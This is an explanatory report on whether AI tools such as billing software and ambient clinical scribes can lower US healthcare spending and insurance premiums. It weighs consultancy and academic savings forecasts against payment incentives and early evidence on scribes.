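# Can AI lower healthcare costs and insurance premiums? The evidence and the rules that savings depend on

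## What does a health insurance premium pay for?

Health insurance spreads the cost of medical care over many people. Members, or an employer or government on their behalf, pay a regular amount called a premium, and the insurer uses the pooled money to pay hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now drafts clinical notes, suggests billing codes, screens bills for errors and helps radiologists read scans. Companies, officials and researchers, mostly in the United States, argue that such tools can cut the cost of healthcare and that premiums will then rise more slowly or even fall. Whether they are right depends partly on how much of the premium pays for work that AI can do, and partly on who keeps any savings.

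### The parts of a premium

Family coverage through a US employer costs an average of $28,303 in 2026, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* of 1,937 private and public employers by KFF, a health research nonprofit. Workers pay $7,471 of that and their employers pay the rest. The premium rose 5% in a year when wages rose 3.7% and consumer prices 2.7%. Over five years the difference is proportionally smaller, with premiums up 28%, wages 26.9% and prices 24.4%.

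Hospital and drug costs make up almost two-thirds of a private-insurance premium, according to *Drug and Hospital Costs Account for Nearly Two-Thirds* (2024), a release from AHIP, the insurers' trade association. BenefitsPRO (2024), a trade publication, listed AHIP's full breakdown. The right-hand column below applies those 2024 shares to KFF's average family premium for 2026, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative.

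| What the premium pays for | Cents per dollar | Of $28,303, about |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital care (outpatient, inpatient and emergency) | 40.7 | $11,520 |
| Prescription drugs | 24.2 | $6,850 |
| Visits to doctors' offices, clinics and urgent care | 11.6 | $3,280 |
| Other outpatient care, such as laboratories and dialysis | 7.1 | $2,010 |
| Insurer's general administration | 4.3 | $1,220 |
| Taxes and fees | 3.4 | $960 |
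| Sales staff, brokers' commissions and other business expenses | 3.3 | $930 |
| Profit | 2.4 | $680 |
| Cost containment, such as claims handling and fraud detection | 2.2 | $620 |
| Quality improvement | 0.8 | $230 |

About 84 cents of each premium dollar pays for care, and about 16 cents goes to the insurer. Federal law limits the insurer's share by setting a minimum medical loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on care and quality improvement. The minimum is 80% for individual and small-employer plans and 85% for large-employer plans, according to KFF's *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*.

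These categories are open to dispute, and AHIP published its figures alongside a call for reforms aimed at drugmakers and hospital billing. Its hospital category includes the fees of doctors who treat patients inside hospitals, so physician care costs more than 11.6 cents. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, publishes figures for the whole country, including Medicare and Medicaid. Its *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* puts hospital care at 31% of health spending, physician and clinical services at 21% and retail drugs at 9%. The American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, argues in *Costs of Caring 2026* (2026) that the hospital share of national spending would fall from just under a third to about a quarter if the drugs and supplies hospitals buy were counted in their own categories.

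### Who bears the cost

The organisation that pays a medical bill often uses other people's money. *National health expenditures, 2024* (Hardiman, 2026), an analysis for the American Medical Association, separates the payer of a bill, such as an insurer, from the sponsor, who provides the money. The United States spent $5.28 trillion on healthcare in 2024. The federal government sponsored 31.3% of it, households 27.6%, private businesses 18.3%, and state and local governments 16.3%. Who gains first from a saving depends on the type of coverage.

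People with individual insurance choose their own plan, usually through the Affordable Care Act's Marketplaces, and federal tax credits pay part of the premium for many of them. The insurer collects a fixed premium for the year, so it bears the extra cost if members need more care than it expected and keeps the difference if they need less, within the limit set by the medical loss ratio. A fully insured employer plan works the same way, except that the employer buys the coverage and usually deducts part of the premium from wages.

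Most Americans with coverage from their own job are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. KFF found that 71% of covered workers were in such plans, including 85% at firms with 200 or more workers and 25% at smaller firms. The "premium" of a self-funded plan is the employer's estimate of what it will spend per worker. The employer saves immediately when care costs less, but it benefits from lower administrative costs at the insurer only if the insurer also lowers its fee.

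Medicare is the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, funded by taxes and members' premiums. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, so lower bills save public money. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, adjusted for the member's health, and the insurer pays for their care. More than half of eligible people are in Medicare Advantage, according to KFF's *Health Insurer Financial Performance in 2024* (2026). Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund jointly, covers people on low incomes, who pay little or no premium. More than three-quarters of its members are in managed care plans, typically run by private insurers that receive a set sum per person. When members' care gets cheaper, the plan gains first, and taxpayers gain once the state lowers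 the sum it pays.

Savings reach people differently in other countries. In a tax-funded system such as Sweden's, people pay no premium for most care, so a hospital that becomes cheaper to run frees public money for other care or lower taxes. In Germany, where closely regulated funds insure most people, a saving would have to show up in the wage-based contributions from workers and employers.

### From a visit to a payment

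Suppose a woman with diabetes and high blood pressure sees her doctor, who changes her medicines. The doctor writes a note recording her symptoms, the examination, the diagnoses and the plan. The doctor or a professional coder then turns the note into codes, one set for her conditions and another for the service. Billing staff put the codes on a claim, the bill that goes to the insurer. The insurer checks that she has coverage, that her plan includes the service and that the codes are consistent with each other. For some services, it also checks that it gave approval in advance, known as prior authorization. It then pays the agreed price, pays less, asks for records or refuses to pay. The patient also owes a share. Among employer plans that charge a flat copayment for a primary care visit, the average is $27, according to KFF.

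Denying a claim creates more work. The American Hospital Association cites a *Health Affairs* analysis in which Medicare Advantage plans denied about 17% of claims at first submission, and 57% of those denials were later overturned.

The amount of a claim depends on how the provider is paid. Much of American medicine uses fee-for-service, in which providers are paid for each visit, test or procedure. If a clinic that receives $100 a visit solves a problem in one visit instead of three, it takes in $200 less, although the patient and the payer are both better off. (Dollar amounts in this and the following examples are illustrative.)

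Office visits are billed by level, usually from 1 to 5. A doctor who reassures a patient about a cold might bill level 2, while a patient with two chronic illnesses and a new prescription would usually justify level 4. Medicare, and many private insurers following its method, set payments using relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance. If a level 3 visit counts for 2.8 units, a level 4 visit counts for 4, and the insurer pays $33 a unit, the clinic receives about $92 for the level 3 visit and $132 for the level 4 visit. The doctor's note has to support the level billed, so a more complete note can bring in about $40 more if it justifies level 4 instead of level 3.

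Medicare and many other payers set payments for inpatient stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG). Each group has a weight, which the payer multiplies by a base rate. With a base rate of $7,000, a hospital receives $4,900 for an uncomplicated pneumonia stay with a weight of 0.7. If the record shows a major complication and the weight rises to 1.3, the hospital receives $9,100. The payment is usually the same whether the patient leaves after three days or six. The hospital therefore gains from treating the patient more cheaply and from recording complications more thoroughly.

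Risk-adjusted payment works similarly, but for a person instead of a hospital stay. If the government pays a Medicare Advantage plan $1,000 a month for a member of average health, and another member's recorded diagnoses predict costs 20% above average, the plan receives $1,200 for that member. The adjustment is meant to keep insurers from profiting by avoiding sick people. It also makes a plan's revenue depend on coding intensity, which is how ill patients appear in billing codes, whether or not their care has changed.

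### Paperwork at the insurer and at the hospital

US private insurers had $306.0 billion left in 2024 after paying for care, or 5.8% of national health spending, Hardiman reports. That sum covers administration, taxes and profit. Governments spent another $66.1 billion administering public programmes. Jason Buxbaum and colleagues at Brown University compared states using regulatory filings for 2023 and found median administrative spending of $599 per person in fully insured plans and $285 in self-funded ones, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Data from Brown University Provide New Insights into Managed Care* (2026). Median profits were $63 and $22, respectively. They conservatively estimate that bringing higher-spending states down to the median would save about $19 billion a year across private coverage and Medicaid, which is well under 1% of US health spending.

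Hospitals and clinics spend more on administration than insurers do, but premiums don't show this spending separately because it is included in the price of care. In testimony to the US Senate's budget committee, Fiedler (2023) estimated that dealing with payers cost providers $396 billion that year. The American Hospital Association's figure is much lower, $43 billion in 2025, because it includes only what hospitals spent trying to collect what insurers owed them. Nearly $18 billion of that went to overturning denials.

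*Who measures the measurers* (Dey, 2026) estimates administrative costs from the cost reports that hospitals file with the government. Among 2,142 non-profit hospitals, general administration made up a median of 17.9% of total cost, ranging from 12.4% at the 10th percentile to 25.1% at the 90th. Dey interprets this twofold spread as a sign of weak oversight but acknowledges that the cost figures alone do not establish the cause. The measure leaves out much of the billing work and the paperwork that clinicians do themselves, and broader definitions in earlier studies give 25% to 49%. Even at 17.9%, the hospital line in the table above would include about $2,060 of general administration per family if the share holds for privately insured patients, compared with $1,220 for the insurer's own general administration.

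Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts administration at 20% to 25% of all health spending, which would be $1.06 trillion to $1.32 trillion in 2024. Subtracting Hardiman's figures for insurers and government leaves roughly $680 billion to $950 billion, most of it presumably with hospitals, clinics and other providers. These numbers are rough. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, whose study Penn LDI describes, examined reports from more than 5,600 hospitals and judged the data too coarse and inaccurate to compare hospitals or target cuts. An outsider would struggle to confirm from such records that AI had lowered a hospital's administrative costs.

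Billing for one surgical procedure costs about $60 in Germany, a little over a quarter of the American cost, and about $6 in Canada, according to Penn LDI's *Penn's Mark Pauly Calls on States to Revive Hospital Competition*. Germany has many insurers, so having more than one payer cannot fully explain the higher American cost.

### Why premiums are rising in 2026 and 2027

The 5% rise in 2026 added about $1,350 to the average family premium. That is more than the insurer spends on general administration in the table, so an AI system that did all that work for free would not have offset the year's increase. Premiums are growing mainly because care and drugs cost more and people use more care.

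How much prices and use each contribute to spending growth is less settled. CMS attributes the fast growth in national health spending in 2023 and 2024 mostly to people using more services and more expensive kinds of service, although hospital prices also rose 3.4% in 2024, their fastest rate since 2007. Hospital care made up 40% of the increase in national spending between 2022 and 2024, according to KFF's *Hospital Spending Accounted for 40% of the Growth in National Health Spending*. The Illinois Department of Insurance (2026), which looked only at that state's commercial markets, concluded that the main driver was rising prices rather than greater use. These findings can both be true, because private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals that have often merged into large groups, while Medicare sets its own prices.

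Drugs account for a large share of cost growth in the newest private-insurance data. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of a large insurer, found that medical costs per person in its fully insured employer plans rose 9%, or $722, in 2025, according to Becker's *Prescription drugs drove more than 40% of fully insured cost growth* (2026). Drugs were about a quarter of spending but over 40% of the increase. Use of specialty drugs rose 13%, and both prices and use rose for brand-name drugs, including the GLP-1 medicines for diabetes and weight loss. Insurers have an incentive to blame drugmakers, but hospitals also report that drug costs are rising quickly. According to the American Hospital Association, hospitals' drug expenses rose 13.6% in 2025, compared with 7.5% for all hospital expenses.

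The association also attributes 19% of hospital cost growth between 2019 and 2024 to sicker patients. It measures sickness by the case-mix index, an average of DRG weights, so some of that 19% may reflect hospitals coding diagnoses more fully.

Insurers' profits explain little of the recent rise. Insurers lost $7.1 billion underwriting comprehensive medical coverage in 2025, including $6.5 billion on individual insurance, according to *U.S. Health Insurance Industry* (2026) by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Such losses give insurers a reason to charge more the following year.

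Buyers of individual insurance also lost a subsidy when enhanced federal tax credits expired at the end of 2025. Insurers had cited the coming expiry as one reason for higher 2026 rates, along with drug costs, labour costs, inflation and tariffs (American Hospital Association, 2025). Wakely, an actuarial consultancy, reports in *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?* that final premiums in that market rose by an average of 26%. An analysis summarised by the American Hospital Association (2026) found that enrollees' own monthly payments rose by 58%, from $113 to $178, and projected that average enrolment would fall from 22.3 million in 2025 to 17.5 million or fewer.

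*Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight* (Appleby, 2026) reported that employers and their workers face further cost increases in 2027. In KFF's survey, 44% of large employers had already raised workers' share of the premium in response to projected costs, 21% had raised deductibles or other charges for most services, and 10% had added controls such as prior authorization. The average worker's contribution to family coverage rose 9% in 2026, nearly twice as fast as the premium.

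## How large are the promised savings, and how were the figures reached?

Forecasts of what AI could save American healthcare range from about $200 billion a year, with the technology of the early 2020s, to as much as $1.5 trillion a year by 2050. Most come from management consultants and an investment bank, whose clients include companies that would buy or sell the tools. The forecasts are hard to compare because some count work that software could do and others count spending that would end.

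### What a savings figure can measure

Suppose a hospital pays its billing staff $20 million a year, and AI could do tasks that account for $16 million of that. This is the technical potential. If the hospital cuts its wage bill by only $10 million, because it still needs people for the difficult cases, its gross saving is $10 million. Software, computing and people to check the output cost $6 million a year, which leaves a net saving of $4 million. A full net figure would also subtract any spending the tool causes elsewhere, such as higher payments by an insurer because the hospital now submits fuller claims. Pass-through is the part of the saving that reaches the people who pay premiums, taxes or medical bills, and it is zero if the hospital charges the same prices as before.

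An AI tool can cost more than it saves. Pearson (2026), in *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?*, gives the example of a tool that saves a health system $10 million in labour but costs $12 million. Pearson runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates digital health products. She also cites a 2025 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, which found that many studies of AI's cost-effectiveness may overstate the benefits because they leave out infrastructure and other indirect costs. Training staff and managing the change to a new system cost money at the start, so spending can rise before it falls.

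### The estimate of 5% to 10% of health spending

In a widely repeated forecast, *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) estimated that wider use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending within five years, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. Three of the four authors were consultants at McKinsey, and the fourth, David Cutler, is a Harvard economist. They released the paper in January 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of academic economists. Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2024) explain the full method in a book chapter with almost the same title.

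They calculated costs by subtracting profits from what hospitals, physician groups and insurers took in during 2019, using McKinsey's own data. They split those costs into administrative and medical, and listed the areas of work where AI could help. For each area they chose a percentage that AI could save, then deducted the yearly cost of running the AI.

One such area, hospital quality and safety, includes software that predicts which patients will deteriorate or return soon after discharge. Hospitals had costs of $1,096 billion, including $508 billion for clinical labour. The assumed savings rate gave a net saving of $15 billion to $25 billion a year, mostly from that labour. Seven other areas, such as operating-room scheduling, supply chains, coding and the handling of denied claims, brought the total saving for hospitals to between $60 billion and $120 billion.

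For physician groups, the list includes predicting which patients will miss appointments and managing referrals. For insurers, it includes deciding claims automatically, handling prior authorization, detecting fraud and finding members who need help to stay out of hospital. Sahni and colleagues left out marketing because a customer gained by one company is usually lost by another.

| Group | Costs in 2019 | Net saving a year | Share of the group's costs | Part of the saving that is administrative |
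|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | $1,096 billion | $60–120 billion | 5–11% | 40% |
| Physician groups | $711 billion | $20–60 billion | 3–8% | 50% |
| Private insurers | $1,135 billion | $80–110 billion | 7–10% | 20% |
| Public payers | $511 billion | $30–40 billion | 5–7% | 20% |
| Other care, such as dentists and home health | $817 billion | $10–30 billion | 1–4% | 50% |
| Whole system | | $200–360 billion | 5–10% of national health spending | 35% |

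The rows for public payers and other care are extrapolations. Sahni and colleagues assumed that public payers could save at about three-quarters of the private insurers' rate, and that dentists, home health agencies and similar providers could save at half the physician groups' rate.

About 80% of the insurers' saving, or $64 billion to $88 billion, would come from paying for less care or cheaper care. That money is income for hospitals and doctors, who can be expected to resist losing it. The groups' costs also overlap. Both the hospitals' list and the insurers' list include preventing readmissions, so the total may count part of that saving twice. A hospital's internal savings don't lower premiums until the hospital accepts lower prices.

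Even if the people who pay premiums received all of the savings, a saving of 5% to 10% would offset one or two years of growth at the 2026 rate. Premiums would then start rising again from a lower level, unless AI also slowed the growth.

The range depends on every organisation adopting the tools at full scale. Sahni and colleagues judged that fewer than 10% of healthcare organisations had fully built AI into their work at the time. They also left out the one-time cost of building the systems, which they put at 1.0 to 1.5 times the annual net saving. That would be $200 billion to $540 billion across the country, not counting the replacement of old core computer systems or the work of getting staff to change their habits. The estimate also leaves out possible savings from drug discovery, medical devices and generative AI, the technology behind ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft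 the clinical note.

Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that their savings percentages come from their experience with clients, and they describe part of their evidence as "less analytically rigorous than traditional economics papers". Their case studies, all from unnamed organisations, include efficiency gains that may not lower spending. One hospital used AI to reschedule more than 25 operating rooms and increased the open time by 30%. It had been losing surgery to its competitors and wanted to perform more operations, which someone has to pay for. Another hospital's virtual agent cut calls to its call centre by nearly 30%, and managers moved the staff to other tasks.

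The insurers' cases come closer to showing a saving. One insurer used AI to choose which doctors and hospitals to investigate for fraud, which helped cut its medical costs by about 0.5%. Another used a model to find members likely to return to hospital and had care managers contact them. Readmissions in that group then fell by about 55%. Sahni and colleagues describe no control group, so the fall could be due as much to the extra care managers as to the model, and some of these patients would have recovered anyway.

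David Chan, a physician and economist at Stanford, reviewed the work in the same book, in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”* (Chan 2024). He accepts expert opinion as a starting point where experiments are missing, but asks for data on organisations that have already adopted AI, even if the data show only correlations. His larger objection is that hospitals paid by fee-for-service in markets with little competition have not usually raised profits by cutting costs, so they may use an effective technology for other purposes.

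Others have tended to leave out these qualifications when repeating the number. *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites only the top of the range, "up to $360 billion", although it also warns about misaligned incentives. Pearson, who doubts that the savings will materialise, still writes that the technology "clearly has that capability". The estimate cannot establish this, because it relies on assumed rather than measured savings rates. Sahni and Cutler returned to the subject with new co-authors in *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (August 2026).

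### Forecasts for paperwork

The boldest forecasts are about administration. In *AI for Healthcare Payers*, an article about insurers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Gorlin, Holobinko and Prasad (2026) write that using AI from end to end can reduce administrative costs by 40%. They give the figure in one sentence, with no data, method, starting year or timetable, and do not say whether they subtracted the cost of the AI. They also urge insurers' chief executives to begin the kind of overhaul that BCG advises companies on. The 40% is therefore best read as a consultancy's view of what is possible.

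Based on the shares AHIP published, general administration and cost containment together take about $1,840 of the average family premium. A 40% cut in these costs would lower the premium by about $740, or 2.6%, if the AI cost nothing and the insurer passed on all the savings. That is a little over half of the premium's increase in 2026.

Sahni and colleagues expected much less from the same work, a net cut of 8% to 14% in private insurers' administrative costs. Newer technology could explain part of the gap, since AI agents can now carry out a sequence of steps that once needed a clerk. Singhal (2026), in *When AI meets healthcare, how should payers react*, reports McKinsey's estimate that 65% to 80% of jobs at a typical insurer consist of processing transactions such as claims, and that software could fully automate all or almost all of those jobs. Their share of administrative costs is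 probably smaller, because clerical jobs usually pay less than the actuarial and clinical jobs that would remain, and an insurer's administrative budget also covers computers, offices and outside services.

For hospital billing departments, McKinsey's *The real future of work in healthcare* promises productivity gains of up to 40%, again based on "our experience". If each worker handles 40% more claims, the labour cost of a claim falls by about 29%. The hospital could then cut its wage bill, or it could keep all its staff and pursue more denied claims, in which case insurers would pay more.

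Sahni and colleagues forecast that AI would remove only 7% to 14% of administrative costs across the US health system, or $65 billion to $135 billion a year, which is roughly 2% to 4% of all health spending. They put administration at nearly 25% of that spending, at the top of Penn LDI's range. Much of the paperwork exists because insurers have different rules and hospitals have different contracts. AI can get through it faster, but removing it would require insurers and hospitals to agree on common rules.

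### Forecasts for 2050 and for the federal budget

Morgan Stanley's *How AI Could Stop Surging Healthcare Costs* (2025) estimates savings of $400 billion to $1.5 trillion by 2050. Hospitals account for $300 billion to $900 billion of this, on the assumption that better staffing, scheduling and supply management cut their costs by 10% to 20%. The other $100 billion to $600 billion comes from drug development. The bank's analysts assume that AI raises the number of newly approved medicines by 10% to 40%, and that these medicines keep people out of hospitals and doctors' offices.

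One of the analysts, Erin Wright, calls the hospital figures "gross cost savings". The cost of buying the new medicines also has to be subtracted from the drug figures, and drug spending is already pushing premiums up. Even savings at the top of the range would not stop healthcare from taking a larger share of the economy. Morgan Stanley calculates that holding health spending at 20% of GDP in 2050, instead of 25% or 30%, would require gross savings of $2.3 trillion to $4.6 trillion a year.

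*The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025), a Brookings Institution paper, simulates AI's effect on federal spending for older people and finds that AI could either raise or lower the deficit. In the model, AI can change how long people live, what a medical service costs and how much care people want. Cheaper services reduce spending, but longer lives mean more years of benefits. Depending on which effect is larger, the annual federal deficit in 2044 could be larger by 1.63% of GDP or smaller by 0.82%.

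The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, has a similar view. In reply to a congressman's question, it noted that AI might affect health costs in many ways, such as by detecting illness earlier. CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, from December 2024, describes the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the federal budget as uncertain. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, CBO's growth forecast includes a productivity boost of 0.1 percentage points from AI, but this figure is for the economy as a whole and is not an estimate of savings in healthcare.

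In McKinsey's newest outlook, *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, Patel and Singhal (2026) report that productivity in healthcare delivery fell by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while it grew by 2% a year in the wider private economy. They project that productivity gains and redesigned operations could raise the profit margins of hospitals and other providers by up to one percentage point. In that projection, providers keep the savings and also collect slightly higher payments from insurers.

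The table sorts the forecasts by what they measure.

| Forecast | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal | Almost all of the 65–80% of insurer jobs that process transactions | Technical potential |
| McKinsey, on hospital billing | Up to 40% higher productivity | Output per worker, not spending |
| Gorlin and colleagues | 40% off insurers' administrative costs | Not defined; at most a gross saving |
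| Morgan Stanley | $400 billion to $1.5 trillion by 2050 | Gross saving |
| Sahni and colleagues | $200–360 billion a year | Saving net of running costs, but not of set-up costs or extra spending elsewhere |
| Harris and colleagues | Deficit in 2044 from 1.63% of GDP larger to 0.82% smaller | Net effect on the federal budget |
| Patel and Singhal | Up to one percentage point on providers' margins | Gains that providers keep |

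Harris and colleagues come closest to measuring pass-through, because taxpayers eventually benefit from a smaller deficit. None of the figures is an estimate of the effect on private insurance premiums.

### The case for larger savings

The optimists' best argument is about labour, which makes up about half of hospital spending according to Morgan Stanley's *Thoughts on the Market*. Treating more patients has always required more hours from trained people, and those hours become more expensive as wages rise across the economy. According to an October 2026 PHTI report described in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), AI allows the amount of care to grow without a matching growth in the workforce, so each additional patient costs less to serve. For example, a nurse who follows 50 people with high blood pressure might follow 500 if software read their home measurements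 and picked out the few who needed a call.

AI could also lower costs by changing who does the work. If it supplies some of a specialist's knowledge, a family doctor can treat patients who would otherwise need a referral, and a nurse can take routine visits that now go to a doctor. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and a nurse's costs $60. A 20-minute diabetes check then costs $50 with the doctor and $20 with the nurse. A 60% reduction in the labour cost of routine care would save far more than faster claims processing, because most of the premium pays for care. The physician and writer Bob Wachter is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine, and the title of his interview with Walker and Gorenstein (2026), *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, states the economic argument bluntly. On this view, the forecast by Sahni and colleagues is too low because it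 leaves out generative AI. They expected the possible savings to grow as such tools reached the market.

Law and payment are both obstacles to these savings. Existing rules on liability, supervision and which professionals may do which tasks were not written with AI in mind, according to the PHTI report. And if the insurer pays the clinic the same price for the diabetes check whoever performs it, the clinic keeps the $30. The doctor can use the freed time to see another patient and bill for that visit too. This may help patients, many of whom wait too long for appointments, but it raises the insurer's spending. Paying a fee for each service an AI provides would probably raise spending substantially, according to the same report.

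Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, conclude that AI is more likely to increase spending than to slow it in the short to medium term, even as it improves access and quality. They call their work a thought exercise, so like the optimistic forecasts, it is not a measurement. Bob Kocher, a partner at the venture capital firm Venrock, argues in Axios' *Future of Health Care* that American healthcare is already very good at producing billable services and codes, and that AI will produce more of both. Hossein Estiri of Harvard Medical School replies in the same article that enthusiasm for billing tools will fade and attention will shift to uses that improve patients' health.

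Both camps mostly agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether anyone with the power to use it has a reason to spend less. In *Could the VA Be the Key to Lowering the Cost*, written for the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, Coleman ranks AI among the most promising ways to reduce health spending but says it needs a setting where the organisation's interests do not conflict with that goal. He proposes the Veterans Health Administration, which runs its own hospitals on a budget from Congress. If care there becomes cheaper, the agency can treat more veterans with the same money. A success would show what AI can save when the same organisation provides care and pays for it, but most Americans do not get their care that way.

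### The precedent of electronic health records

In 2005, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, made a similar forecast for electronic health records. They estimated that the records could save the United States about $81 billion a year through greater efficiency and safety, once nearly all providers used them. The Congressional Budget Office objected in 2008 that RAND had measured the technology's potential effect instead of its likely effect. RAND's researchers had relied on studies that found benefits and set aside those that did not. They had also assumed that providers would change how they worked, although many payment methods gave them little reason to.

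In 2013, the RAND researchers Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones revisited the forecast in the journal *Health Affairs*. They found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, and annual health spending had grown by about $800 billion since the forecast. Spending might have grown even faster without the records, so that growth does not prove that they saved nothing. The researchers blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers' failure to reorganise their work. They still thought the original promise could be met if those faults were fixed.

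Chan also compares AI with electronic records. Fewer than 5% of hospitals had adopted electronic record systems by 2008, and widespread adoption came only after federal legislation gave hospitals strong incentives. Hospitals also rarely connected their data with other systems until the law pushed them to. Gioino (2026), in *Google launches Gemini for healthcare*, reports that in November 2026 John D'Angelo, the chief executive of the New York hospital system Northwell, was still complaining that patients have scans repeated, and money is wasted, because their records are spread across different places. According to Google, its AI can bring those records together, which is much of what electronic records were supposed to make possible.

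The forecast by Sahni and colleagues has two of the weaknesses that CBO found in RAND's: it estimates potential savings under full adoption, and its case studies are successes. Unlike RAND's, it deducts running costs and discusses at length why organisations might fail to adopt the tools.

The comparison with electronic records is weaker for AI that does the work itself. People still have to type information into an electronic record, so these records saved labour only where staff changed their routines. AI that drafts notes, assigns codes and writes appeals replaces some of the labour directly. It can also read free text from incompatible systems, which makes poor data exchange less of a problem. Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle, at least in administration, where tools that fit fee-for-service payment have spread fastest.

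CBO's objection about payment applies fully to AI, and rapid adoption may make the problem worse. Hospitals once had to pay people to search their records for every billable diagnosis, but software can now do it at very little cost per patient.

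## Has AI made healthcare paperwork cheaper?

The clearest evidence on AI and administrative labour is about ambient AI scribes. Clinicians who have one spend less time writing notes, usually saving some minutes a day. Two American health systems have also reported cash savings, both from no longer paying people to take notes. When hospitals buy scribes for doctors who used to type their own notes, most add a cost and save time that they cannot easily turn into money.

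### How an ambient scribe works and what it costs

When a patient comes in for a diabetes check, the doctor asks permission to record the visit and starts an AI scribe on a phone or desktop computer. Speech-recognition software turns the conversation into text and separates the two voices. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, picks out the medically relevant details and drafts a note under the usual headings. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

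At Vanderbilt's medical centre, the recording app sent a transcript to Microsoft's cloud, and within minutes draft text for the history, examination, results and plan appeared in the note template (Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). Other scribes are separate from the record system, so the doctor has to copy the text across. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues watched clinicians in the English Midlands use both integrated and separate scribes (2026, *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*). The separate scribes were easier to adopt, but the integrated ones seemed likely to be more efficient in the long run. Clinicians also had to say their reasoning aloud so that the scribe could record it.

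Checking the draft note limits how much time an AI scribe can save. The draft can leave out a symptom or include something nobody said, and the doctor remains responsible for the note.

Most health systems pay $200 to $600 a month per physician for an AI scribe, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI gains ground but affordability lags*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* gives a wider range of $99 to more than $600 a month, or roughly $1,200 to more than $7,200 a year. Prices may fall, since the physician network Doximity now offers a free scribe. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and billing, treats that offer as a sign that basic transcription is becoming a commodity.

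The cost of an AI scribe includes training as well as the subscription. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cleveland Clinic trained 5,748 clinicians before giving them access, and that 4,826 of them used the scribe at least once. After a year, clinicians who had already used it at least 50 times had it on in 70% of eligible visits. The paper gives no figure for time saved, and some of its authors work for Ambience, the company that sells the scribe.

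### How much time clinicians save

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (*JAMA*, April 2026), is the broadest controlled study. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe, and compared how documentation time changed for clinicians with and without one, a method called difference-in-differences. Per eight hours of scheduled patient care, documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours for clinicians with a scribe and rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours for those without, a difference of about 13 minutes. After adjusting for the number of visits and for differences between clinicians and between months, the researchers estimated a saving of 16.0 minutes, or 10%.

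Total time in the record system fell less, by 13.4 minutes (3%). The researchers suggest clinicians spent some of the time they saved on other work in the record, such as checking notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance.

Adopters also delivered 0.49 more visits a week than expected from the comparison group, a gain of 1.7%. Before adjustment, weekly visits fell in both groups, by about 1.5 among adopters and 1.8 among non-adopters, so the gain was mostly a smaller decline. None of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for the scribe.

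Results varied widely around these averages. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 39 minutes of record time and completed nearly two more visits a week, while fully qualified physicians saved 8 minutes and showed no clear change in visits. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits cut documentation time by 27 minutes and completed one more visit a week, but only 32% of adopters used it that much. Heavy users may differ from light users in ways the researchers could not measure. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. The most reliable estimates cover only the first five months.

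Randomised trials avoid self-selection. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to two months with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with a rival product called Nabla, or with their usual way of working. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% in the Nabla group relative to the control group. The difference for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used each product in only about three visits in ten, so the trial measured the effect of offering a scribe more than that of using one all day. Physicians also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

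The University of Wisconsin's health system ran a smaller trial of a scribe from the company Abridge. The 66 participants had agreed in advance to use the technology, and they used it for a median of 71% of their notes. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the scribe cut time in notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. After-hours work also seemed to fall, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, which they traced to how they had converted the data to a standard day. Abridge did not fund the trial.

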